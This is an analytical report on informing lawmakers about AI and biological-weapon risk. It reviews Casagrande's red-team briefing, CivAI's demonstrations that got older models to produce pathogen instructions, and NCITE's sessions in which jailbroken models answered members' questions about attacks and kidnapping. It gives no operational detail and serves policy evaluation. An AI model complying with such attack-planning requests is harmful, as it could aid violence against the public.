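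After the sessions, both groups would answer new questions that the briefing had not answered. If the speaker has just said that four of 77 beginners with AI finished the laboratory tasks, asking for that number tests only memory, so it would be better to ask about a study the speaker did not mention. For example, staff could estimate the chance that AI at least doubled novices' accuracy on hard written biology questions. It did, so a low estimate would suggest complacency. They could also estimate the chance that AI raised novices' accuracy above 50%. It did not, so a high estimate would suggest too much alarm.

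Most of the questions could be about existing facts, so that the agency can mark the answers at once. In the study of NATO officials, overconfidence was similar on facts and forecasts, though somewhat worse on forecasts. A few predictions that resolve within months would still be worth including, because policymakers have to make decisions about models that don't exist yet.

The wording of the questions also needs care, because the officials tended to believe whatever a question suggested. When half of them judged a statement and half judged its opposite, the two groups' average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. The agency could use the same technique by asking half of each group whether AI helped with a task more than a search engine did, and the other half whether it helped less or about the same. Otherwise, a briefing that only made people more likely to say yes could appear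 to have taught them something.

Haaland and colleagues also warn that a number in a briefing can pull later answers towards it, even on unrelated questions. Someone who has just heard that AI beat 94% of experts may give higher percentages for everything. Some questions should therefore ask for an answer that isn't a number, such as which of two laboratory tasks beginners found harder.

The retest should come later, when that effect has faded. Haaland and colleagues report that follow-ups usually come one to eight weeks after people receive the information. A longer gap is a harder test of memory, but more people drop out. Some researchers present the follow-up as an unrelated survey so participants don't give the answers they think the organisers want. An agency could hardly do that to legislative staff without damaging trust, but a university could include the questions in a broader survey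 on science policy.

The agency would then compare the two groups' Brier scores, separately for people whose first estimates were too low and those whose first estimates were too high. It should also check whether the briefed staff could tell true statements from false ones or had only become more cautious. A single session with 30 people would be too small to detect an improvement like the one among the NATO officials, so the agency would need to combine results from many sessions that used the same questions.

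Before the first session, the organisers should write down how much improvement they expect. METR found such predictions a very useful reference point for the laboratory trial. DellaVigna and Vivalt's results suggest that the organisers will expect too much.

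## Live demonstrations of AI misuse for lawmakers

Few members of Congress will take a course on AI or read a report on a laboratory trial, but many will watch a half-hour demonstration. Since 2023, several groups have used demonstrations to show officials and lawmakers how AI responds to questions about weapons. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took test tubes to a White House briefing. CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI through live software, took an app to congressional offices. NCITE, a DHS-funded university research centre, let members type their own questions into models without safeguards.

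### Test tubes at the White House

In April 2023, Casagrande carried a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. It held test tubes of synthetic DNA (a dozen, according to Hersman and Nelson), including possible ingredients for a deadly disease. Casagrande told the officials he met there that a chatbot had helped choose them. Riley Griffin described the meeting in Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), based on accounts from officials who were in the room.

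The chatbot was Claude, made by Anthropic, which had hired Casagrande to test it. A team that included virologists and microbiologists had spent more than 150 hours questioning it while posing as bioterrorists. Bloomberg doesn't report who paid for the briefing, but Anthropic had paid for the testing it drew on. Companies rarely pay for findings that make their product look dangerous, which is a reason to take these seriously, though they also suited a company that presents itself as the cautious AI developer.

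Casagrande called the box a stunt, and Griffin said it "struck the imagination of Washington". Six months later President Biden signed the order that led to the DHS report, and Griffin's reporting suggests that these early briefings started much of the government's work on AI and biology. But the order covered far more than biology and came at the end of a year in which AI was widely discussed in Washington, so it is impossible to tell how much the box contributed.

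The tubes proved that a specialist could get hold of the DNA, which was possible partly because some of the companies that sell it check their customers less strictly than others. Neither account mentions anyone assembling the contents, or a second team that tried to do as well with only a search engine. When Bloomberg's host asked what a chatbot could add to ordinary searching, Griffin replied that researchers had been struck by how good it was at brainstorming. Those researchers knew what to ask and which suggestions were worth pursuing, so their impression may not hold for a beginner.

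Retellings exaggerated the demonstration. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, described the box's contents as easily available chemicals and wrote that the stunt had "confirmed" that "anyone with an internet connection" could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. But a former weapons inspector filled the box with help from a team of virologists, so the stunt couldn't confirm what anyone with an internet connection could do. Two years after the briefing, nearly all the beginners in Active Site's trial failed to finish the core tasks, even with much better models.

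### CivAI's tour of Washington

CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials by January 2026, when TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* described them. CivAI's app got two popular but older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Viewers could click for an explanation of any step they didn't understand. CivAI does not let the public use the app.

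TIME doesn't say who paid for the tour, and CivAI names no donors in its description of itself. Two software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, founded CivAI in 2023. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, they don't pitch particular policies and want only to give policymakers a foundational education. TIME called the app a new lobbying tool. Both descriptions have some truth. CivAI states that it wants a world that "holds AI developers responsible" for the harm they cause to others, and a presenter who never mentions a bill can still choose an example that makes one seem urgent.

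Other organisers have been more open about wanting legislation. Congressional staff and one member, Bill Foster of Illinois, tried AI tools, including some that designed viruses, at an exhibition on Capitol Hill. The Center for AI Policy, the nonprofit that ran the exhibition, said in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* that it was confident the event would help motivate Congress to pass a law.

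The strongest reaction to CivAI's app came from senior staff in a congressional office that deals with national security and intelligence. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told them that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. The staff were shocked, according to Hiregowdara, the only source for the exchange.

TIME's reporter also saw the app and found it jaw-dropping, but cautioned, as most accounts of demonstrations do not, "I'm no biologist". The reporter could not confirm that the instructions would have worked. Google said that it could not verify research it had not been able to review, and that someone with a CBRN background should assess the answers. Anthropic had asked independent experts to judge how much its models could help a novice make a pathogen, and by that measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the threshold for danger.

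CivAI replied that it had shown the output to independent experts in biology and virology, who found the steps "by and large correct". This is the best evidence for the demonstration, and it suggests that the output was not nonsense. It would be stronger if CivAI had said how many experts it consulted and how they graded the answers, because small errors matter a great deal in a long procedure. If a procedure has 20 essential steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, most people would call the output by and large correct, but the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Beginners would catch far fewer of the mistakes than skilled people would, so they might be unable to use instructions that a skilled person could.

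Hansen gave a reporter a private demonstration in August 2025, and acknowledged that recreating a virus would still take many challenging steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials (Gross, 2025). *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, the resulting article, also quotes Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, as saying that AI had brought bioengineering within reach of "an ambitious high school student" with some of the right tools. The results of the Active Site trial, in which most participants were undergraduates, give that claim little support.

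CivAI also estimates that about 30,000 people in the world could have recreated a dangerous virus in 2022, that AI had raised the number to 200,000 by 2025, and that it could reach 1.5 million in 2028. Gross does not report how CivAI arrived at these figures. The trial can't settle whether they are right, because the estimated increase of 170,000 people between 2022 and 2025 is only about one in every 47,000 people alive, far too few to show up among 153 volunteers. An audience that has just watched a model answer question after question is poorly placed to notice that the estimate rests on separate evidence, or to ask what that evidence is.

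### Members of Congress at the keyboard

On 22 April 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) joined the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed-door session on "jailbroken" AI models, whose safeguards no longer work. NCITE is a taxpayer-supported center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which DHS made a centre of excellence in 2020 under a ten-year agreement. Nickel (2026), in Politico's *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI*, reports that the session was for all House lawmakers, while NCITE later said it was for the committee's 33 members. Nobody published an attendance count. The committee called the event bipartisan, but every member named or pictured in the published accounts is a Republican.

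Researchers and students set up laptops with several American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. The members typed questions about attacks, explosives and other violence, and the models answered them. NCITE also gave reporters a comparison from its research, in which an ordinary commercial model declined to help plan an attack on a public celebration and a model without safeguards complied.

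The session alarmed members. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the session had given members new urgency about regulating AI, and that August Pfluger of Texas called what they had seen "very scary". NCITE (2026) quoted its lead researcher, Sam Hunter, as saying that no other experience in a 20-year career had had more impact.

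The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September for an all-day exhibition, this time open to all of Congress. Don Bacon of Nebraska visited all seven laptop stations. NCITE (2026) reports that Bacon had not known such models existed and that attendees were generally surprised. Pedro Allende, the DHS under secretary for science and technology, argued that no briefing paper could match the experience of typing in an attack plan and seeing the result, which he called "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". Allende's directorate is one of NCITE's partners within DHS, so he was assessing a project that his own directorate sponsors.

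### What an answer on a screen proves

CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible" because people can use the software themselves. A demonstration proves that the model answered, but the audience has to take the rest on trust, including whether the answer was right, whether it went beyond what a search engine would have found, and whether anyone in the room could have carried it out.

After the April session, Gabe Evans, a congressman from Colorado, told Politico that people could ask a model without safeguards how to make a nuclear bomb, and that the models "gave answers to all of those things". No doubt they did, but the answers could have been accurate, as limited as an encyclopaedia entry, or confidently wrong, and Evans had no means of telling which. The few people who could have told are mostly weapons specialists with security clearances, who would not be free to explain their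 judgement to a reporter. An attacker with a perfect answer would still need nuclear material, so the answer to this question reveals less about the danger than the answer to almost any other question a member could have typed.

Most of the April session was about bombings and shootings, where the members' alarm may have been better founded. Those attacks need far less skill than CBRN attacks and no rare material, so an attacker with a plan faces fewer obstacles. But the members did not distinguish between the two kinds of attack when they spoke afterwards. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said in a video that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". Nothing described in the accounts of the session could have supported that claim.

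CivAI's earlier work shows that lawmakers can check some demonstrations of AI misuse more easily than others. At a 2025 event in Sacramento sponsored by two campaigning organisations, CivAI showed legislative staff simulated scam emails, fake news stories and deepfakes. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California assembly, had let CivAI clone his voice and image, and called the copies "strikingly accurate". He was well placed to judge, since he knows his own voice and face. A page of virology from the same presenters would look just as convincing to him whether it was right or wrong.

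A layperson can also judge a model's manner. An official who watches a chatbot encourage a violent plan learns something true about that chatbot without needing an expert to interpret it. Hunter told NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that the models' tendency to encourage users was more worrying than the information they gave, because an isolated person might take the encouragement seriously.

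### False beliefs that a demonstration can correct

The staff who had heard from the lobbyists believed that company safeguards stopped models from giving this kind of help. After CivAI's visit, they could hardly still believe this. The change mattered because an aide who thinks safeguards always work has little reason to ask whether anyone tests them. The belief is still false for well-known products. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported in November that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

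A written briefing could have stated the same fact, and some surely had, but people can't discount what they have just watched happen the way they discount a written claim from an organisation with a cause. A live demonstration is very good at refuting the claim that "the safeguards always work", because one counterexample is enough. It is much worse at showing how often something happens or how much it matters, because the audience would need many cases and something to compare them with.

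The demonstration could also have replaced one false belief with another, if staff left thinking that the company had lied to them or that safeguards were worthless. CivAI used older models, and TIME notes that companies had since tightened the safeguards on their newer and more powerful ones, which the lobbyists may have been talking about. Staff needed to hear which models they were looking at, how old these were, and whether the trick still worked on current ones.

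NCITE's audience learned that people can easily obtain models without safeguards and run them in private, an important fact that Bacon, for one, had not known. Ogles, however, thought that such software came from "kind of the black market", and NPR pointed out that it is on ordinary public websites. The difference matters because police can pursue a black market, but lawmakers face a harder choice over a lawful website with many respectable users, particularly as some people have good reasons to want unrestricted models. Hunter told NPR that police, for example, might use one to simulate an attack.

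NCITE also told its September audience that the number of these models had grown from zero in 2023 to more than 5,000. NPR had reported more than 6,000 on a single website in May. The growth shows that altering models has become easy and popular, but it is a bad measure of danger, because 5,000 versions of a weak model can't do anything the original couldn't.

Pfluger concluded that "guardrails need to be attached" to AI. The models on the laptops had mostly come from developers who did attach guardrails, which other people then removed. A law requiring companies to install safeguards would do little to prevent this. Measures that might do more include keeping dangerous biological material out of training data, testing open-weight models before release, and asking websites to restrict the most dangerous ones. NPR described all three, along with their drawbacks. Bacon discussed defences with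 the researchers in September, but none of the members' published remarks after the April session mentions these options, so the session seems to have conveyed the danger much better than the choice Congress faces.

### How the organisers judged success

Every account of these events describes the audience's reactions. Officials were startled, staff gaped at a screen, and Lowenthal called CivAI's session "a wake-up call". An Arizona election-security official who borrowed CivAI's software to train county staff reported that many more people now said they really got it. None of the accounts mentions asking the audience the same question before and after. Bacon's surprise and the staff's exchange with CivAI come closest to evidence of learning, but the presenters reported both.

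Presenters have an incentive to shock lawmakers. NCITE says lawmakers were so shocked and impressed in April that they asked the centre to return and show everyone else. If an expert had instead explained that half of the answers were wrong and most of the others were available in a library, the members might have learned more, but the centre would probably not have been invited back. Reporters also prefer shocking demonstrations. Demonstrations can therefore become more alarming over time without any dishonesty by presenters, as long as audiences ask to see the alarming ones again.

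Demonstrations can also give people false reassurance. If a model had crashed, refused or produced obvious rubbish, members could have concluded from one weak model and a few questions that the whole subject was hype. The two models in CivAI's app were already old when TIME saw them, and as of December 2026 they are very far behind the best. A biologist who found mistakes in their answers would have learned little about current systems.

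### A more informative half hour

The easiest addition to a demonstration would be a web search for comparison. While a member questions the model, someone at the next desk could search for the same information with AI summaries turned off. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), from the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, applied this standard in a large written test of 27 leading models. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The organization's press release adds that "A refusal rate is not a safety rating", a caution quite relevant to demonstrations using models that never refuse. The test judged only the text of the responses, not what a person could do with it.

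A specialist then has to mark the answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members put ten questions to a model without safeguards and it answers all ten. The specialist judges six of the answers to be correct, and the person with the search engine has found four of those six. The model has then given correct information that the search missed on two questions out of ten. Members need to hear these figures, because otherwise they would remember only that the model answered every question. They also need the specialist's view of how serious the two answers are, because those could be the ones that matter most.

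Grading answers during the demonstration carries its own risk, because a specialist who points out that the fourth step is wrong has corrected the instructions for everyone present. It would be safer to give each answer only an overall grade. No single expert could grade answers about pathogens, nerve agents and nuclear physics, so the organisers would have to bring several specialists or confine the session to one kind of weapon. Models also give different answers to the same question, so a single live answer may be unusually good or bad. The organisers could ask each model the same questions 50 times in advance, have experts grade those answers, and report the results beside the live one.

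NCITE's decision to conceal the names of its models was sensible because it avoided publicizing which models could be misused. It also prevented members from finding out later how capable the models were. The presenters could have withheld the names and still told the audience how old each model was and roughly how it compared with the best ones available.

Last, the presenter should explain what an attacker would still lack after getting a correct answer. This takes one sentence for a nuclear weapon but longer for a biological one, because the obstacle there is mostly skill and the presenter would have to explain how far newer models may have lowered it. Hansen gave a reporter a short version of this explanation and could presumably give it to a congressional office too. A slide on the Los Alamos chatbot's imaginary red button would also help.

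All this would fit into the time that members already gave NCITE in April. A committee could also have members answer the same four written questions before and after the session. One question might be whether a law requiring companies to install safeguards would have any effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

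## Field experiments on how legislators respond to information

Organisers of a demonstration can see how lawmakers react to it, but not how they would have reacted to a fact sheet instead. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign officials to receive different information during their ordinary work, then compare what the officials do. One such experiment was about AI policy. Others, on subjects from veterans' benefits to tax collection, went further and measured what officials supported or believed.

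### Emails about AI to every state legislature

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes emails that the researchers and an AI think tank sent to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others received neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three kinds of email had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics. The researchers also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

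The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Both increases are relative to the control group's rate, so the absolute gap is smaller than six percentage points. If 5% of the control offices engaged (an invented figure) and each kind of email went to a third of the offices, about 2,400, expert information would have engaged 6.4% of its offices and stories 6.7%, a difference of about seven offices.

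The ethical version did as well as the competitive one, so an agency writing to legislators about AI and biological weapons has little reason to present the subject as a race with China to get their attention. Stories and facts both did better than background about the sender, so the agency shouldn't open by describing itself either.

A click means that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to see more, but not that anyone finished the fact sheet, understood it or told the legislator about it. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff say that stories are as persuasive as expert information and suggest that they help legislators learn about a topic quickly, but the experiment measured neither persuasion nor knowledge. It would have counted a click as a success even if the legislator had read about Williams and concluded that facial recognition is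 nearly always wrong.

Testing knowledge by email would have been difficult. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports on a follow-up survey that asked 7,355 state legislators about AI, including how much they already knew. Only 129 offices answered, just under 2%. An agency that emailed a quiz after a briefing would probably hear from the few people most interested, so it would do better to ask its questions before the briefing ends.

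Well-staffed legislatures responded more to the emails than part-time ones did. Schiff and Schiff point out that the offices most in need of information were the hardest to reach. States with less experience of AI policy also responded more, which is encouraging for anyone teaching a new subject. But AI was new to most state legislatures in 2021. Legislators now hear about it often, and it has become more partisan, so the same emails might get a weaker response today.

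### Stories compared with expert information

Later experiments suggest that it matters whose story the sender tells. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials at Penn State, each of which sent roughly 6,000 to 11,000 emails about substance use to federal and state policymakers already interested in the subject. In the first two trials, recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often if the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In the later trials, the sender told someone else's story, and recipients opened the emails, answered them and clicked on the fact sheet less often.

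This doesn't fit neatly with the first experiment, in which an email about Robert Williams, a stranger to the sender, worked well. The experiments had different subjects and audiences, and readers may not expect the same sincerity from a think tank as from a named researcher. For AI and CBRN risks, the most cautious conclusion is that a biologist could briefly explain why they came to work on the problem. These trials give much less support for telling someone else's story about an attack that never happened, which could also mislead, as the retellings of Casagrande's White House briefing did.

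Two experiments from 2026 tested stories on members of the public. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual climate report with AI-written letters in the voice of a future person or the reader's future child. The experiment, with 1,654 parents, found little evidence that the letters increased support for climate policies or willingness to donate, and making the letter personal did not help. *The As-If Machine* can't show whether stories work better than facts, because the expert text in its science-funding experiment, with 1,007 participants, was itself a story about a girl cured of cancer by an immunotherapy.

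None of these studies tested whether stories leave people with more accurate beliefs. In the only experiment on AI policy, facts attracted about as much attention as stories, so an agency loses little by leading with facts.

### Briefings in a state legislature

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured legislators' positions on bills, an outcome closer to a decision. Zelizer worked as an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus in a state legislature that the dissertation does not name. Over about a month, Zelizer briefed 76 legislators on bills then before them, nearly all in person and one at a time. A random draw picked four of the study's 16 bills for each legislator, and the legislator's positions on the other 12 served as a comparison.

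Legislators also received a short printed report on each bill, covering the problem, current law, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards the credit limit on a public scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the bills they were not briefed on, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% range about 1 to 10). This amounts to about 16 extra cosponsorships across the 304 pairings of a legislator with a briefed bill. The effect was about the same for bills that reached a floor vote, which legislators would have heard of anyway, so the briefings probably did more than remind them that a bill existed.

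One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings described. Among legislators who had not been told about the error, 93% voted for the bill. Support was 17 points lower among those who had. Only about 19 of the 76 legislators were briefed on this bill, so the gap amounts to roughly three votes, and Zelizer singled the bill out after the fact. Still, the result is some evidence that legislators respond to the content of a briefing, rather than simply becoming more favorable to any bill a helpful person mentions.

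Zelizer finds this reassuring. But the sponsor corrected the error after the briefings, and the legislature then passed the bill, so the briefed legislators may have been objecting to a version that no longer existed. Legislators briefed on the weaknesses of a current AI model could easily be in the same position a few months later.

Briefings mostly won over legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. In the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) warns that better information also polarised positions, because unsympathetic legislators were not convinced. Another of the dissertation's experiments had more hopeful results. A caucus of first-term members from both parties picked bills at random to discuss at its meetings. The discussions raised support for those bills, most of all among members outside the sponsor's party.

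Information also spread to legislators who had not been briefed. Most members of this legislature shared office suites, and having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as getting the briefing in person. This happened only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators ask a colleague when they have to vote. An organiser with few experts could therefore visit one member in each suite, though a mistake in the briefing would presumably spread just as well.

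Zelizer had unusually favourable conditions. The members were part-time and had little staff support, no committee specialised in veterans' affairs, and none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The bills were fairly uncontroversial. A legislator who hears a briefing on AI, by contrast, will soon hear a competing one. Still, all 76 legislators agreed to meet when an insider asked, so personal visits might reach the part-time legislatures that ignored Schiff and Schiff's emails.

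### How much weight officials give a study

The most direct evidence on beliefs comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, recruited 764 municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, at conferences in 2017 and 2018. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Most then saw the result of a real study and gave a new estimate. On average, the officials offered lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn one study's result.

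On average, officials gave about two-thirds weight to their earlier opinion and one-third to the study. An official who had expected an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations (a common unit for test scores) and learned that a study had found 0.1 would therefore move to about 0.3. But few officials followed this average pattern. About 28% didn't change their estimate, 15% moved away from the study's result, and 13% overshot it. Rounding explains some of this, because the tablets accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

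Officials gave more weight to larger studies, though not nearly enough by the usual standard. Under the simplest version of Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining old beliefs with new evidence, the right weight for a study is

*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

where *n* is the number of children in the study and *m* is the number of children that the official's earlier opinion is "worth". Suppose *m* is 130. A Jamaican study of 130 children then deserves a weight of 50%, and a Colombian one of 1,420 children deserves 92%. An official who gave the Jamaican study 50% but responded to size only as strongly as the Brazilian officials did would give the Colombian one about 64%. Hjort and colleagues call their own calculation suggestive, because it assumes that a study's reliability depends only on its size.

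Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found something similar in a 2020 paper that Hjort and colleagues discuss. They showed a hypothetical study to participants at a World Bank workshop on evaluating programmes, and the median participant gave it half the weight. Participants responded too little to the width of confidence intervals. They also responded more to good news about a policy than to bad news, which would make them too optimistic over time. Hjort and colleagues looked for this optimism bias among the Brazilian officials and did not find it, so it would be premature to design a briefing around it.

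People in both experiments gave too little weight to sample size, and this matters a great deal for AI and biology. The Los Alamos pilot, with ten participants, found a benefit from AI, while the Active Site trial, with 153, found none. An aide who hears about both results might conclude that the evidence is evenly split. Printing a confidence interval beside each result probably won't be enough, given how people at the World Bank workshop treated confidence intervals. A presenter should weigh the results for the audience and say that the pilot is too small to count for much. Neither experiment tested this remedy, but both give a reason to try it.

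### A 45-minute session for mayors

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes what governments do. The sample was 1,818 mayors who attended a national conference in late 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research about letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and about 38% of those invited came. A local presenter explained how researchers test a policy, summarised the studies in plain language and took questions, and the mayors left with a printed brief.

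Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached 81% of them. In the group without invitations, 32% used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is uncertain (95% range roughly zero to 21 points). Because the mayors who attended were younger and better educated than the others, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. The difference before scaling would have been about four points, which is closer to what an agency should expect from sending invitations.

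The result for beliefs is statistically stronger. The session had given mayors a main estimate that letters increase tax compliance by 12%. More than a year later, attendance had reduced the average gap between people's estimates and that figure by about 20%, from about 7 percentage points to 5.6. Tax officials' estimates improved too, although the invitations had gone to mayors, so some mayors must have passed the information on or shared the brief. The gap was measured from the presenter's own figure, so a session that taught a wrong number equally well would have scored just as highly.

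Reminder letters are also cheap, easy to send and not very controversial, and the invitation came from an organisation the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

### Putting researchers in touch with Congress

Legislative staff have questions throughout the year, so a one-hour briefing can't answer them all. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which finds out what evidence an office needs and connects the office with researchers. In an earlier pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

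In the full trial, the researchers randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive this support or go without it (*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Issues in Science and Technology). They concluded that the service increased the use of research in legislation. With 96 offices, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects. In a related trial, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023, *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*) studied state legislators' use of research in public statements.

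Legislators can use research without learning from it. In *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) studied congressional staff and the scientists who spend a year working beside them, and found that offices most often use science to support positions they already hold. A bill could cite three studies on AI and pathogens because an aide looked for studies on one side, and this would still count as progress under the trial's measure.

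The pilot supports offering staff a specialist to call. For AI and CBRN risks, staff would usually need two, since few specialists know both subjects.

### Carrying the results over to AI and CBRN risks

Experience will eventually correct a mistaken briefing on tax reminder letters, but not one on biological weapons. A mayor who sends the letters can see within a year or so whether more people are paying, whereas a legislator who votes to require checks on DNA orders may never learn whether the checks stopped anyone. Most of the audience for a biological weapons briefing also couldn't check the material themselves, so the organisers would have to find the errors, for example by having a second specialist review it beforehand.

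Remembering a finding for a long time is also less helpful when the finding is about AI capabilities. The Brazilian mayors still remembered the figure on reminder letters after 15 months, which is good because that evidence changes slowly. An official who remembered 15 months later that four of 77 beginners with AI had finished Active Site's tasks would be relying on a result from models several generations old.

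Giving officials a newer study may not fully solve this. In the Brazilian experiment, officials gave the second study they saw about 30% less weight than the first. That was reasonable, because both studies covered the same kind of programme and the first had already informed their opinion. But if a trial of 2027 models contradicts the 2025 trial, it should largely replace the old result as a guide to current risk. The presenter needs to say so, or officials may roughly average the two results. The organisers should also keep a list of everyone they have briefed and send them corrections, which might have helped the legislators who had heard about the flawed veterans bill.

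Timing is harder to get right. Legislators in Zelizer's study consulted their colleagues about bills that reached the floor, so they should be attentive to a briefing shortly before a vote. But by then many offices will have taken a position, and Akerlof and colleagues' findings suggest that they would use the briefing mainly to defend it. An early briefing for staff and a short reminder before the vote would be a sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested that combination.

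There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that briefed officials on AI and then tested what they had learned, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Rutgers (2024) announced a fairly close project, which planned to send policy briefs on AI to state legislators with scientific training and track their legislative activity. This would show what the legislators did but not what they understood. The experiment that gave NATO officials a two-minute briefing did measure accuracy, but the briefing was about overconfidence about world affairs.

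The closest recent test of AI teaching involved the public. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a short warning before a conversation in which a language model tried to change their minds. The researchers asked for participants' opinions before and after, and reported that the warning helped protect people from persuasion. That is useful if the model is misleading them, but a person who resists every argument will also resist the correct ones. A similar test for officials would need to include some true claims that they ought to accept.

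Zelizer's method would suit such a test. An agency could prepare short briefings on 16 factual topics, such as what a benchmark score measures or whether a developer can recall an open-weight model. It would brief each legislative office on four of them, chosen at random, and then ask every office about all 16. No office would go without a briefing. With 76 offices, the agency would have 304 answers on briefed topics and 912 on the others, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 59%.

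The topics would have to be fairly separate, because an aide who learned what benchmarks measure might also do better on a question about laboratory trials. Offices that share a suite should get the same four topics. Otherwise, aides would tell one another the answers, and the briefings would look less effective than they were.

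## Who informs the US Congress about AI and biological risk

Seventeen scientists, executives and campaigners met US senators behind closed doors on 6 December 2023 to discuss how AI might cause a catastrophe. It was the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had started because committee hearings alone seemed inadequate. The Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer and three other senators, counted more than 150 experts at the nine forums.

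In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer promised to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), he then gave each participant thirty seconds to state a probability of doom from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could match people at most mental tasks) and a probability of hope. Nobody could check the accuracy of these forecasts in time to help a senator. Malo Bourgon, who runs a research institute concerned with such risks, gave a double-digit figure but said afterwards that an exact number wasn't particularly useful.

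Only two senators besides the four hosts attended any of the Senate's eighth AI forum, so most of the Senate could learn from it only by reading written records. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists 15 of the 17 participants. The statements by Rocco Casagrande and Alexander Titus are mainly about AI and biological weapons.

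### What Casagrande and Titus told the senators

Casagrande (2023), in *Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, reported that the leading models could give accurate and useful information about every stage of making a biological weapon. Casagrande chaired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that tested models for Anthropic and other developers, and had taken test tubes to the White House that April. The firm's staff had asked the models several dozen questions, each at least ten times because the answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

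Casagrande also said the models were improving. The firm tested versions that simulated models from up to a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and found them significantly worse than current ones. Casagrande expected the mistakes to fade and thought that models able to truly help an attacker might be available within a year.

RAND and Gryphon had asked several teams to write plans for an attack, to test whether a model helped them beyond what they could find on the internet. Teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, but not the scientific side. Casagrande called this result preliminary because there were few teams, and said the lack of a large comparison was a major shortcoming of the work.

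Titus (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, offered no measurements. Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California who had led biotechnology policy at the Defense Department, had asked people who were testing models how much of the information was already on the internet. Titus knew of nobody who had made that comparison. The other statement to senators reported one, though on a small scale.

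Titus warned that if Congress overestimated the risk, it might restrict tools that scientists need to develop medicines and improve crops, and people could die as a result. If it underestimated the risk, the technology would advance with no good way to measure the danger. Titus wanted researchers to establish baselines and wanted senators to hear from economists, doctors and ethicists as well as AI and biosecurity specialists. This was sensible advice, but Titus did not estimate how much harm overreaction might do.

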